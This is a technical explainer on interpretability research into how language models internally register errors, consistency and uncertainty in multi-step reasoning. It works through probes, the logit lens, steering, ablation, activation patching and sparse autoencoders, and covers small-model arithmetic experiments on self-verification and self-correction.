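# How language models represent consistency and uncertainty during multi-step reasoning

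## What is an internal check, and how do researchers look for one?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is right. In these chains, a model sometimes writes a wrong step and carries on, and sometimes writes "Wait" and goes back to try something else.

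The numbers inside the network often carry information about these mistakes, even when the text shows no sign of them. Researchers disagree about what this information is and whether the network uses it. One possibility is that the model checks its own work. In the strict sense, self-verification is a computation that tests an answer against something that would expose an error, and whose result affects what the model does next. Much of the research on error signals tries to find out whether a given signal affects the model's behavior or only registers the error.

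### Inside a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The Qwen-2.5 models give every digit its own token, so the number 13 takes up two, as Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues note in *The Validation Gap* (2025). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the methods for studying such networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ as a sum:

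$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention part adds its output. Each layer adds to the existing state, and the running total is called the residual stream. Because the total is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to it.

The attention part consists of attention heads. A head at one position assigns weights that add up to 1 to that position and all earlier ones, then copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position separately. So for a model to compare a number in its second step with a number in its first, an attention head has to bring information about both to the same position. An earlier layer can't use a result that is only computed in a later one, unless the model writes the result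 as text and reads it back in.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Consistency, correctness, uncertainty and self-judgement

Suppose a shop sells 4 boxes of 17 pencils and 5 loose pencils, and a model has to work out the total. It writes: "4 × 17 = 58. 58 + 5 = 63. The shop sold 63 pencils." The product should be 68 and the answer 73.

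The steps are consistent, since the second starts from the number the first produced and the last sentence repeats the total, but the answer is wrong. Consistency means only that two parts of the reasoning agree, while correctness means agreement with the truth. A chain can also contradict itself and still end at the right number, as in "4 × 17 = 58. 68 + 5 = 73".

Uncertainty is how widely the model's probability spreads over possible continuations or answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that each number is a single token, and that just before writing the product the model gave 58 a probability of 0.9 and 68 a probability of 0.1. The model was fairly certain of a wrong answer. If it had given each number a probability of 0.5, it would have been uncertain but might have written the same text.

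Self-judgement is the model's reply when someone asks whether its answer is correct. For the 63 pencils, it may reply "yes" and add that it is 95 per cent sure. This rating is its verbal confidence, which is generated as text like the rest of its output and need not match the 0.9 inside the network.

The four properties are correlated in ordinary data. Models tend to be right more often when their probability is concentrated, and a "yes" is more common after a right answer than after a wrong one. A signal that tracks self-judgement will therefore also predict correctness, and researchers can only distinguish the two by testing cases where the model misjudges its own answer.

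### Three explanations for a signal that predicts errors

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in the hidden states at the end of a chain that predicts whether the answer is wrong. The most interesting explanation is recomputation. If the chain contains 4 × 17 = 58, the model calculates the product again inside its layers, gets 68, and compares the two numbers. A simpler explanation is surface matching, in which the model compares the tokens in the chain without calculating what they should be. It would detect no error if the second step repeated the 58 from the first. The pattern could also reflect difficulty. The model often gets some kinds of question wrong, and hidden states that encode the kind of question would predict errors even if the model never checked its reasoning.

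Four versions of the pencil calculation show where the explanations make different predictions.

| Chain | Do the steps agree? | Is the answer right? | Would recomputation flag an error? | Would surface matching flag one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 17 = 68. 68 + 5 = 73. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 × 17 = 58. 58 + 5 = 63. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 × 17 = 58. 68 + 5 = 73. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
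| 4 × 17 = 68. 58 + 5 = 63. | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Recomputation and surface matching would give different results only for the consistent error, so a study that plants only inconsistent errors cannot distinguish between them, however well its signal performs. A signal that tracked only difficulty would be equally strong for all four chains, because the question is the same, and it would be present before the model wrote its first step.

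Comparing visible numbers is sometimes an adequate check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance 20, 14 and 40 to make 28. After each attempt the model writes "(this works)" or "(not 28)". The target is given in the prompt and doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so comparing the latest result with it exposes a failed attempt, though it would miss an arithmetic error that happened to give 28. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification and contrast it with prior-based verification, which requires general knowledge. The pencil question gives no target, so a model could catch the 58 only by recalling or computing 4 × 17.

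### Measuring uncertainty and error signals

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 58 and 0.1 to 68, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. Two equally likely numbers give 1 bit, and four give 2.

Entropy can measure uncertainty about the next token or about the final answer. If a model is about to start a sentence with either "So" or "Thus", at 0.5 each, the entropy over the next token is 1 bit even if the model's answer is already settled. To measure uncertainty about the answer, a researcher can sample ten reasoning chains for the same question and count the final answers. If six end in 63, three in 73 and one in 68, the entropy over answers is 1.30 bits. When a study reports "entropy" without naming the kind, the term could refer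 to either.

Most studies of signals that predict errors report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong chain has a higher error score than a randomly chosen right chain, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two wrong chains score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right chains score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right chain. The wrong chain scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

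A score can have a high AUROC without depending on the reasoning at all. Suppose a model answers ten easy questions, nine of them correctly, and ten hard ones, only one correctly. An error score that is 1 for every hard question and 0 for every easy one ignores the reasoning chains entirely. Yet of the 100 pairs of a wrong and a right chain, it ranks 81 correctly, ties 18 and reverses one, which gives an AUROC of 0.90 when ties count as half. Within the hard questions alone, or the easy ones alone, every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

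*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It reports an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting errors from hidden states at the first reasoning step, before any error appears in the text. This result could reflect the problem's difficulty or an early commitment to a bad plan, but it can't reflect detection of the eventual error, because the model hasn't written it yet.

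Calibration is a different matter from ranking. A calibrated model that reports 80 per cent confidence is right about 80 per cent of the time. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

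Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.6, and gets three right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the average calibration error is 0.15. The AUROC is 0.5 because the more confident answers are right no more often than the others. A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives five right answers 0.9 confidence and five wrong answers 0.8, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but the calibration error is 0.45.

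Not all papers use "calibration" in this sense. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces calibration as the alignment of predicted probabilities with actual correctness, but its formal condition requires only that higher scores go with a higher chance of being right. This condition concerns only ranking, so a score could satisfy it even if every stated probability were far off.

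### Reading hidden states: the logit lens and the probe

The simplest way to inspect a middle layer is to decode it as if it were the last. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate hidden state, $\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. Lee and colleagues did this for their CountDown model at the point just before it output a verdict on an attempt, averaging over 300 samples. In the last few layers, tokens such as "SUCCESS", "yes" and "bingo" appeared after correct attempts, and "not" and a Chinese phrase meaning "does not conform" appeared after failed ones.

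Such a result shows that the state at that layer already favours certain words, but not whether those words affect what follows. Failing to read a layer also proves little, because middle layers may store information in a format that the output matrix cannot decode. The lens can also mislead. In one task, Xie and colleagues found that the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B put more than 90 per cent of its probability on "True" regardless of the question, and they had to rebalance the readings layer by layer. A refinement, the tuned lens, learns a small translation for each layer to bring its reading as close as possible to the final output. But Barez and colleagues point out that the trained translation tends to show where the model will end up and skip the steps on the way.

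A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. It is a small classifier, and in its usual linear form it computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\hat{y}$ the estimated probability that, say, the chain is wrong. With a toy hidden state of (2, −1), weights of (1.5, 1) and $b = -0.5$, the inner sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probe puts the chance of an error at 0.82. Researchers collect hidden states from many chains, label each chain right or wrong, adjust $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the labels, and then test the probe on chains that it has not seen.

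If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the property is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the hidden states' values can pick out information that goes with the label. If the probe does poorly, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether it is linearly decodable. A more powerful probe finds more, but some of its accuracy may come from what the probe itself has learned rather than from the hidden states. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels, and the gap between the two accuracies shows how much comes from the hidden states.

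A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If most of the wrong chains come from hard questions, the probe can separate the sets by difficulty instead of correctness. It can also rely on surface appearance if the planted errors look odd. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests for this second problem by comparing kinds of planted error. Its probe stayed well above chance on off-by-one errors, which were the hardest to distinguish by surface features. This is evidence that the probe was not merely detecting strange-looking numbers.

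A probe cannot show that the model uses the information, because later layers may never read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from vision networks that count the objects in an image. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the positions that held the objects, yet altering those positions did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, the same positions did influence the answer, although the probe could barely read the count there. The study's proposed explanation is that early on, the objects' positions pass information to the position that produces the answer. After that transfer, the count remains at the objects' positions, but the network no longer uses it.

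*The Knowing-Saying Gap* found a similar hint for errors in reasoning. When the researchers replaced the corrupted value in the chain, the probe's alarm rate fell from 96–100 per cent to 32–39 per cent, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. Perhaps the state that the probe detected was not causing the wrong answers, and the paper claims only that this state can be decoded.

### Changing hidden states: steering, ablation and patching

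To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change that information inside the model and watch the output. To choose what to change, they often compute a difference-of-means direction, which is the average hidden state for cases with a property minus the average for cases without it. For example, if two wrong reasoning chains have the states (2, 1) and (4, 1) and two right chains have (1, 1) and (1, 3), the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the direction is (2, −1). On its own, this shows only that the groups differ on average along that direction. Other differences between the groups, such as chain length or question difficulty, also affect the direction.

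Steering adds the direction $v$ to the hidden state $h$ while the model generates text, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights of a probe can serve as $v$. By adding their probe's weights, Lee and colleagues could make the CountDown model announce a solution it had not found or reject one it had found. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it, because a large $\alpha$ may cause the behaviour by some unintended route.

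In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that makes a reasoning model backtrack, or abandon a line of thought and try another. To test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, they compared their direction with random noise, the average hidden state, amplified activations, and directions taken from sentences that set up the problem or drew a deduction. Their direction had a much stronger effect than any of these, although random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. But when they used the direction as a probe, it was present nearly everywhere in the text and did not match actual backtracking well. They suspect that it is one of several inputs to the model's decision to backtrack.

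Ablation switches a component off. Researchers replace its output with zeros or with its average over many texts, which is slightly better because zero has no special meaning for a network. Lee and colleagues took 300 cases in which their model had found and confirmed a solution. Whenever the model was about to judge an attempt, they disabled three of its 576 attention heads, all of which attend to the target number. In nearly every case, the model rejected the correct solution and kept searching. They also switched off a small set of MLP weights that promote words like "success". This lowered the probability of the word "this", as in "this works", but "this" remained the most likely next token. The three heads were therefore decisive for the verdict, while some of what the logit lens had revealed was not.

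An effect of this kind shows that the component is necessary for the behaviour on the cases tested. It does not show what the component computes, and other components may be just as necessary. The absence of an effect is harder to interpret, because a head that matters a great deal can look unimportant in an ablation test if another head compensates for its loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes such backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its function. In one study it cites, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

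Researchers can also delete one piece of information and leave the component running. Amnesic probing removes from a hidden state the part that lies along a probe's weights:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The toy state (2, −1) becomes roughly (1.08, −1.62), and the probe now returns 0.38 for it, as it does for every other state after the same procedure. If the model then performs worse, the deleted information was probably contributing to its performance. Barez and colleagues warn that if performance doesn't change, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

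Activation patching is more precise than deletion, since it replaces an activation with one from another run. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt on which it shows the behaviour of interest, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads a similar prompt on which it behaves differently.
3. In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the stored one from the clean run.

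In studies of error detection, the "clean" prompt is, confusingly, the one that contains the mistake. For example, the clean prompt might be "4 × 17 = 68. 58 + 5 = 63", which the model labels "invalid", and the corrupted prompt "4 × 17 = 68. 68 + 5 = 73", which it labels "valid". The measure is the logit of "invalid" minus the logit of "valid". If this is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the patch has restored (1 + 2)/(3 + 2), or 60 per cent, of the gap between the two runs. Large studies seldom run every patch, and often use a gradient-based approximation called edge attribution patching.

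A successful patch in this direction shows that the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the network. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If a verdict requires two heads working together, restoring only one doesn't bring the verdict back, though breaking either one removes it. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the verdict back, but breaking one leaves the verdict unchanged.

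Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts. Researchers can patch from "The Louvre is in" to find where a model stores the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", but they would need to patch from the same sentence in Italian to find where it stores the language. The pencil prompts above differ in both validity and surface agreement, so this experiment can't show whether a head that restores the verdict "invalid" is recomputing the product or just matching digits. A pair made from the first two rows of the table would be better because both chains are consistent but only one is right.

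Patching can also damage the model's output, because a hidden state from one text may make no sense in the middle of another. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the researchers patched states from correct chains into wrong ones to see whether this would repair them. The output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero. From this and three other failed interventions, they conclude that the error signal is a "diagnostic readout" and does not drive the outcome. The patching result is weak evidence for that, because making the output incoherent would reduce accuracy to zero even if the signal did drive the outcome.

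*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) treats a similar failure more strictly. The study tried to steer which candidate answer a model would mention next, and set a test in advance that the intervention had to pass. The intervention failed, so the paper calls the result uninterpretable. A follow-up experiment replaced the whole hidden state at one layer with the state that had preceded the mention of a different candidate. Over 397 swaps, the model's average probability of naming that candidate next was 0.70, against 0.28 for the original candidate. The state clearly controls the next mention. But the swap replaces all the information in the state at that position, so it cannot show that the particular variable a probe reads is responsible.

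Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), found that how researchers corrupt the prompt and how they measure the effect can each change which components appear important. They also suspect that some corruptions push a model into states it never enters in normal use. The audit procedure in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore has reviewers confirm that the corrupted input is the kind the model would normally receive, and repeat the analysis with other prompts and measures.

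### Sparse autoencoder features

Probes and difference-of-means directions find only what the researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$h \approx Dz, \quad \text{with most entries of } z \text{ equal to zero}$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, called features, and $z$ records how strongly each is active. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$. Researchers then collect the texts on which a feature is most active and name the feature, for example "arithmetic mistake" or "expression of doubt".

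An active feature shows that a recurring pattern is present, but the feature's name and its role in the computation remain hypotheses until researchers ablate the feature or steer with it. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A general feature can also fail to activate where it should because a more specific feature has absorbed part of it. For a property that researchers can label, an autoencoder may add little. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines at probing tasks.

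Autoencoders break a direction into parts, which allows a test that a probe alone cannot provide. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks autoencoder features by how well they align with a probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Some features rank high on both measures, and others only on the first. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than ablating an equal number of probe-only or random features. The text stayed coherent throughout, so damage to the computation does not explain the difference. Many of the features that the probe used to recognise a behaviour had little to do with producing it, and the probe's weights did not show which ones.

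## Can a small model learn to compare its reasoning steps?

A large language model learns from so much text that nobody can say which examples produced a given error signal. Small models trained from scratch avoid this problem because researchers generate every training example and know how many contain mistakes. In *emergent reasoning*, Zhong (2026) describes one such experiment, conducted with Wang and Alazali. They trained a tiny network to continue short chains of arithmetic, some of which contained mistakes. Partway through training, its predictions became very uncertain whenever two lines of a chain were inconsistent. The researchers interpret this as an implicit form of self-verification.

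### The arithmetic task

In the task, called Arithmetic Expression Reasoning, each chain has a prompt, one reasoning step and an answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap round after 96 and −1 becomes 96. Every number from 0 to 96 is a single token, so the whole chain takes eleven tokens. The main model is a transformer with three layers, two attention heads per layer and hidden states of 128 numbers. It learns to predict each token from the first arrow onwards.

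The researchers then added noise. With probability ε₁ they replaced the numbers in the prompt with random ones, and with probability ε₂ they independently did the same to the reasoning step. The final answer was always that of the original expression. A chain with a corrupted step might read "2 × 9 − 19 → 41 − 7 → 96". Here the prompt leads to 96 and the step to 34, and nothing in the chain shows which to trust. Corrupting the prompt as well as the step makes both sources of the answer unreliable, by amounts that the researchers control. It would make little sense in ordinary reasoning, where the question defines the right answer.

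A model can predict the answer in three ways. In stepwise reasoning, it uses only the step and would answer 34. In skip-step reasoning, it ignores the step and works from the prompt, so it would answer 96. In mixed reasoning, it uses both. All three give the same answer on a clean chain, so accuracy there cannot distinguish them. The researchers instead swapped the reasoning step for another random one and checked whether the model's top answer changed. The interventional non-flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer stayed the same. It is 0 if the answer depends entirely on the step and close to 1 if the model ignores the step.

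### How noise and training time change the model's method

Without noise, the trained model reasoned stepwise, although skip-step reasoning would have fitted the data equally well. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, since computing the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the prompt. Two variations support this explanation. The model still relied on the simpler expression when it came before the longer one. When the researchers made the prompt harder, with expressions of the form (a + b) × c − d, the model tolerated more noise in the step before it stopped using the step.

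For a given level of prompt noise, the model kept following the reasoning step until the step's noise passed a critical level, and then the non-flip rate rose sharply. Zhong reports that the model still reasoned stepwise even when the step was slightly noisier than the prompt.

With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, one model used all three methods in turn over 62,500 training steps. It learned the format of the chains within the first thousand steps. It then reasoned stepwise and got about 90 per cent of answers right, as expected when a tenth of the steps are corrupt. In the mixed phase, accuracy hardly changed, but the model's predictions on inconsistent chains became almost uniform over the 97 numbers. The entropy of its predictions rose for a while, even though the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the data, kept falling. Finally, the model switched to skip-step reasoning,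 entropy fell again, and accuracy reached about 99 per cent.

Other noise levels stopped this progression early. With ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.1 the model remained in the mixed phase, and with ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01 it continued to reason stepwise. The timing of the phases varied considerably between random seeds. A five-layer model trained on the same task passed through the early phases so quickly that its entropy showed no temporary rise, but the rise returned when the model was given a harder version of the task, modulo 113.

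This order also varies across training setups. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), small transformers learning to compare and sort found shortcuts to the answer first and followed the written steps only later. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) studies models whose intermediate steps are hidden vectors instead of text. Their accuracy can rise during training while their answers respond less to changes in the steps, which resembles the drift in the arithmetic task.

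### What should the model predict when the steps disagree?

Near-uniform output is far from the best response to a contradiction. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) sets out the standard result that the ideal predictor under this loss is Bayesian, meaning that it gives each possible answer the probability that the evidence supports. These probabilities are easy to work out for the arithmetic task. The figures in the rest of this subsection are the writer's own calculations and assume that a corrupted expression is equally likely to give any of the 97 results.

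Call the prompt's result A and the step's result B, and suppose they differ. For A to be right, the step must be corrupt, and the prompt must be either clean or corrupt in a way that happens to give the right number. The same holds for B with the roles reversed. Any other number can be right only if both expressions are corrupt. The relative weights are therefore

$$w_A = \varepsilon_2\left(1-\varepsilon_1+\tfrac{\varepsilon_1}{97}\right),\quad w_B = \varepsilon_1\left(1-\varepsilon_2+\tfrac{\varepsilon_2}{97}\right),\quad w_{\text{other}} = \tfrac{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}{97}$$

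where the last weight applies to each of the 95 remaining numbers. At ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.1, A and B get about 47 per cent each and all the other numbers share 5 per cent. The entropy is 1.1 nats (a nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). At ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, the prompt's answer gets 91 per cent, the step's answer 8 per cent, and the entropy is 0.38 nats. A uniform prediction over 97 numbers has an entropy of 4.6 nats, so a model that spreads its probability evenly throws away nearly everything that the two expressions reveal.

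The table gives the average loss, in nats, for four ways of predicting the answer. Each of the first two rules predicts a single answer with the right level of confidence.

| Rule | ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.1 | ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the reasoning step | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Spread evenly if the two disagree | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Use only the prompt | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Make the best use of both | 0.21 | 0.04 |

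In the right-hand column, the loss falls from the first rule to the second and from the second to the third, the same order in which the phases appeared. Near-uniform output can therefore improve on stepwise reasoning even though it uses the evidence poorly. The reported accuracy is also consistent with this explanation. The two expressions agree in about 89 per cent of these chains, and the shared result is almost always right, so a model that guessed on the rest would score about 89 per cent.

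With equal noise, an even combination of the two expressions would be worse than ignoring the prompt. The researchers say that this model stays in the mixed phase because combining both expressions gives the smallest loss, but that is true of the best combination, not an even one. Their measurements show that the model did not reach the best prediction within the 62,500 steps, and they suggest that it got stuck at a poor solution. It is less clear how flat the model's output was, because they assign a model to a phase by finding the closest of three reference patterns.

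Small transformers can produce finer gradations. Agarwal and colleagues trained models of about 2.7 million parameters on tasks with known ideal predictions, such as inferring a random one-to-one mapping from examples. The models' probabilities came within about a thousandth of a nat of the ideal ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. So the crude response in the arithmetic task needs an explanation other than model size.

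The model may have detected the conflict before it could calculate the prompt's answer. The reasoning step normally repeats the prompt's last number, such as the 19 in "2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19". By Zhong's description, noise replaces the numbers in a corrupted step, so "41 − 7" no longer contains the 19. A model could detect this just by matching numbers, without doing any arithmetic. If it had not yet learned the two-operation calculation, it would have good reason to doubt 34, the result of "41 − 7", but no way to calculate the correct answer. At ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, its best prediction would then give 34 a probability of about 9 per cent and spread the rest evenly over the other answers. The entropy would be 4.5 nats, close to that of a uniform distribution.

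This would also explain the five-layer model's behavior. A deeper network may learn the calculation from the prompt so quickly that it spends little time able to detect a conflict but not resolve it, and a larger modulus would bring that period back. The idea is untested, but a simple experiment could corrupt only the first number of the reasoning step, turning "18 − 19" into "41 − 19". If uncertainty still rose in the mixed phase, matching the repeated number could not be the cause.

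### Two measures of the model's internal response

The researchers also looked inside the network for signs of a consistency check. They paired consistent chains, marked +, with inconsistent ones, marked −, and computed two contrasts. The hidden state contrast concerns the last layer's output vector $h$ at the position where the model predicts the answer:

$$\text{HSC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl|\,\|h_i^+\|_\infty - \|h_i^-\|_\infty\Bigr|$$

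The norm $\|h\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the entries of the vector $h$. If a consistent chain gives (3, −7, 2) and its inconsistent partner gives (4, 1, −2), the norms are 7 and 4, and the pair contributes the difference, 3.

The attention contrast compares the raw scores that determine how strongly each position attends to every other in the last layer. Let $S_i$ be the table of these scores for chain $i$:

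$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|S_i^+ - S_i^-\|_{\text{op}}$$

The operator norm is the largest factor by which the table of differences can stretch a vector, so a large value means the two chains produce very different attention scores. At ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, both contrasts rose steeply as the model entered the mixed phase and fell when it moved to skip-step reasoning.

A rise in the hidden state contrast adds little evidence beyond the entropy result. The network computes its answer probabilities from the last layer's output, and in the mixed phase these probabilities are sharply peaked for consistent chains and nearly flat for inconsistent ones. The hidden states must differ to produce such different probabilities. The attention contrast comes from earlier in the computation, but the paired chains contain different numbers, which can change attention scores whether or not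 they contradict each other. Comparing two consistent chains with different numbers would show how large that effect is.

### Does the arithmetic model verify its own reasoning?

In the mixed phase, the output depends on whether the prompt and the step agree, so the network must combine information from both. This does not show that it contains a separate check for agreement. Suppose one part of a network adds 4 to the logit of the prompt's result, another part adds 4 to the logit of the step's result, and all other logits are zero. If the results match, that number has a logit of 8 and a probability of 97 per cent. If they differ, each has a probability of 27 per cent and the entropy is 3.2 nats (again the writer's own calculation). Such a network would be confident about consistent chains and uncertain about inconsistent ones, although no part of it computes whether the two results agree.

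Interventions inside the network could distinguish these possibilities, and other researchers have used them to study the "consistency heads" of pretrained models. In this study, the researchers changed the written reasoning step but did not ablate, patch or steer any internal component to test whether the high entropy depends on it. Their two contrasts show only correlations with the phase of training.

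The conflict also has no effect beyond flattening the model's probabilities. After the reasoning step, the model produces one number and the chain ends, so it cannot reject the step, recalculate it or report a problem. It gets no more answers right in the mixed phase than before, and accuracy later improves because the model has largely stopped using the step. Under the strict definition of self-verification, this is at most half of the process, because the model is sensitive to the disagreement but does not correct it. Zhong calls the rise in entropy "indicative of self-verification behaviors" in large models, but this extrapolates from eleven-token chains, and in longer reasoning entropy also rises when the model is only choosing between wordings.

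### A comparison that researchers can trace

A simpler model shows how a network could come to compare what it has learned with what it reads. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In some sequences both attributes were correct, and in the others both were random. A wrong first attribute therefore means that the second is random, and a model that uses this information achieves a lower loss. The reduction is largest, at one bit, when half of the sequences are true.

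The researchers could read this model's mechanism from its weights. The network retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts the one in the text. When the two match, they largely cancel, leaving a short vector. A normalisation step then divides the vector by its length, which enlarges the remaining logits and makes the next prediction more confident. When the two differ, they don't cancel, so the vector is longer and the next prediction is flatter. The network learned this comparison after it had learned the facts.

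The arithmetic model may work similarly, since its hidden state contrast also measures a difference in size between hidden states, but nobody has shown this. Ravfogel and colleagues show that ordinary next-token training can produce a comparison without true/false labels, provided that the comparison helps predict later text. The arithmetic task meets that condition, because at equal noise the best use of both expressions cuts the loss on the answer from 0.77 to 0.21 nats.

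### From error signals to corrections

In a longer chain, a model has later steps in which to act on an error. For *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of artificial school problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. They kept the arithmetic easy by using numbers modulo 23, and trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on correct solutions only. The models' typical mistake was to start defining a quantity before working out everything it depended on.

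In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues examined what happens inside the model just after it makes such a mistake. Once the model had written "Define", the name of a quantity and "as", a probe predicted whether that quantity could be calculated yet. The probe was right 99 per cent of the time across all the quantities in a problem. On the model's own mistakes, it detected that the quantity could not yet be calculated only about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers call this pattern "regretful" and suggest that the information becomes available once the model has named the quantity in full and turns to calculating it. Part 2.1 found that some other mistakes could be predicted from the model's hidden states before it began its solution.

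The probe's signal alone did not help much. The researchers wrote a program that deleted each sentence the probe flagged and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. On one set of problems longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 78 to 80 per cent. The gain was much larger with a perfect detector, so the probe's missed errors and false alarms limited the improvement. The program had to act on the signal, because the model by itself would have carried on.

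Changing the training data had a far greater effect. Ye and colleagues trained new models on solutions that contained deliberate false starts, each followed by a marker that cancelled it. With a 50 per cent chance of a false start at each step, accuracy on the same problems rose from 78 to 95 per cent, although these models saw fewer problems in total. The models produced the cancelling marker themselves and then tried something else. Lightweight fine-tuning did not teach this to a model already trained on error-free solutions. Learning to correct errors required large changes to the weights, even though learning to detect them took almost no extra training.

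Later work found a similar gap in pretrained models. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. The solutions contained planted errors, each followed by an admission and a correction. On Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 model recognised 94 per cent of planted errors but only 8 per cent of the errors that a model trained on clean solutions had made naturally. On multiplication, it recognised 78 per cent of the natural errors but corrected only 40 per cent. In many of the failures, it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned separate circuits for calculating a step and checking it, without learning to use the check to change the calculation.

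Researchers can also build the link between checking and correction into the procedure. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 1 to 16 million parameters to label each of their own steps as right or wrong, using labels from an external checker during training. If the model labels a step as wrong, the procedure discards it and the model tries again. This meets the strict definition of self-verification, although the researchers supplied both the training labels and the rule for discarding and retrying steps.

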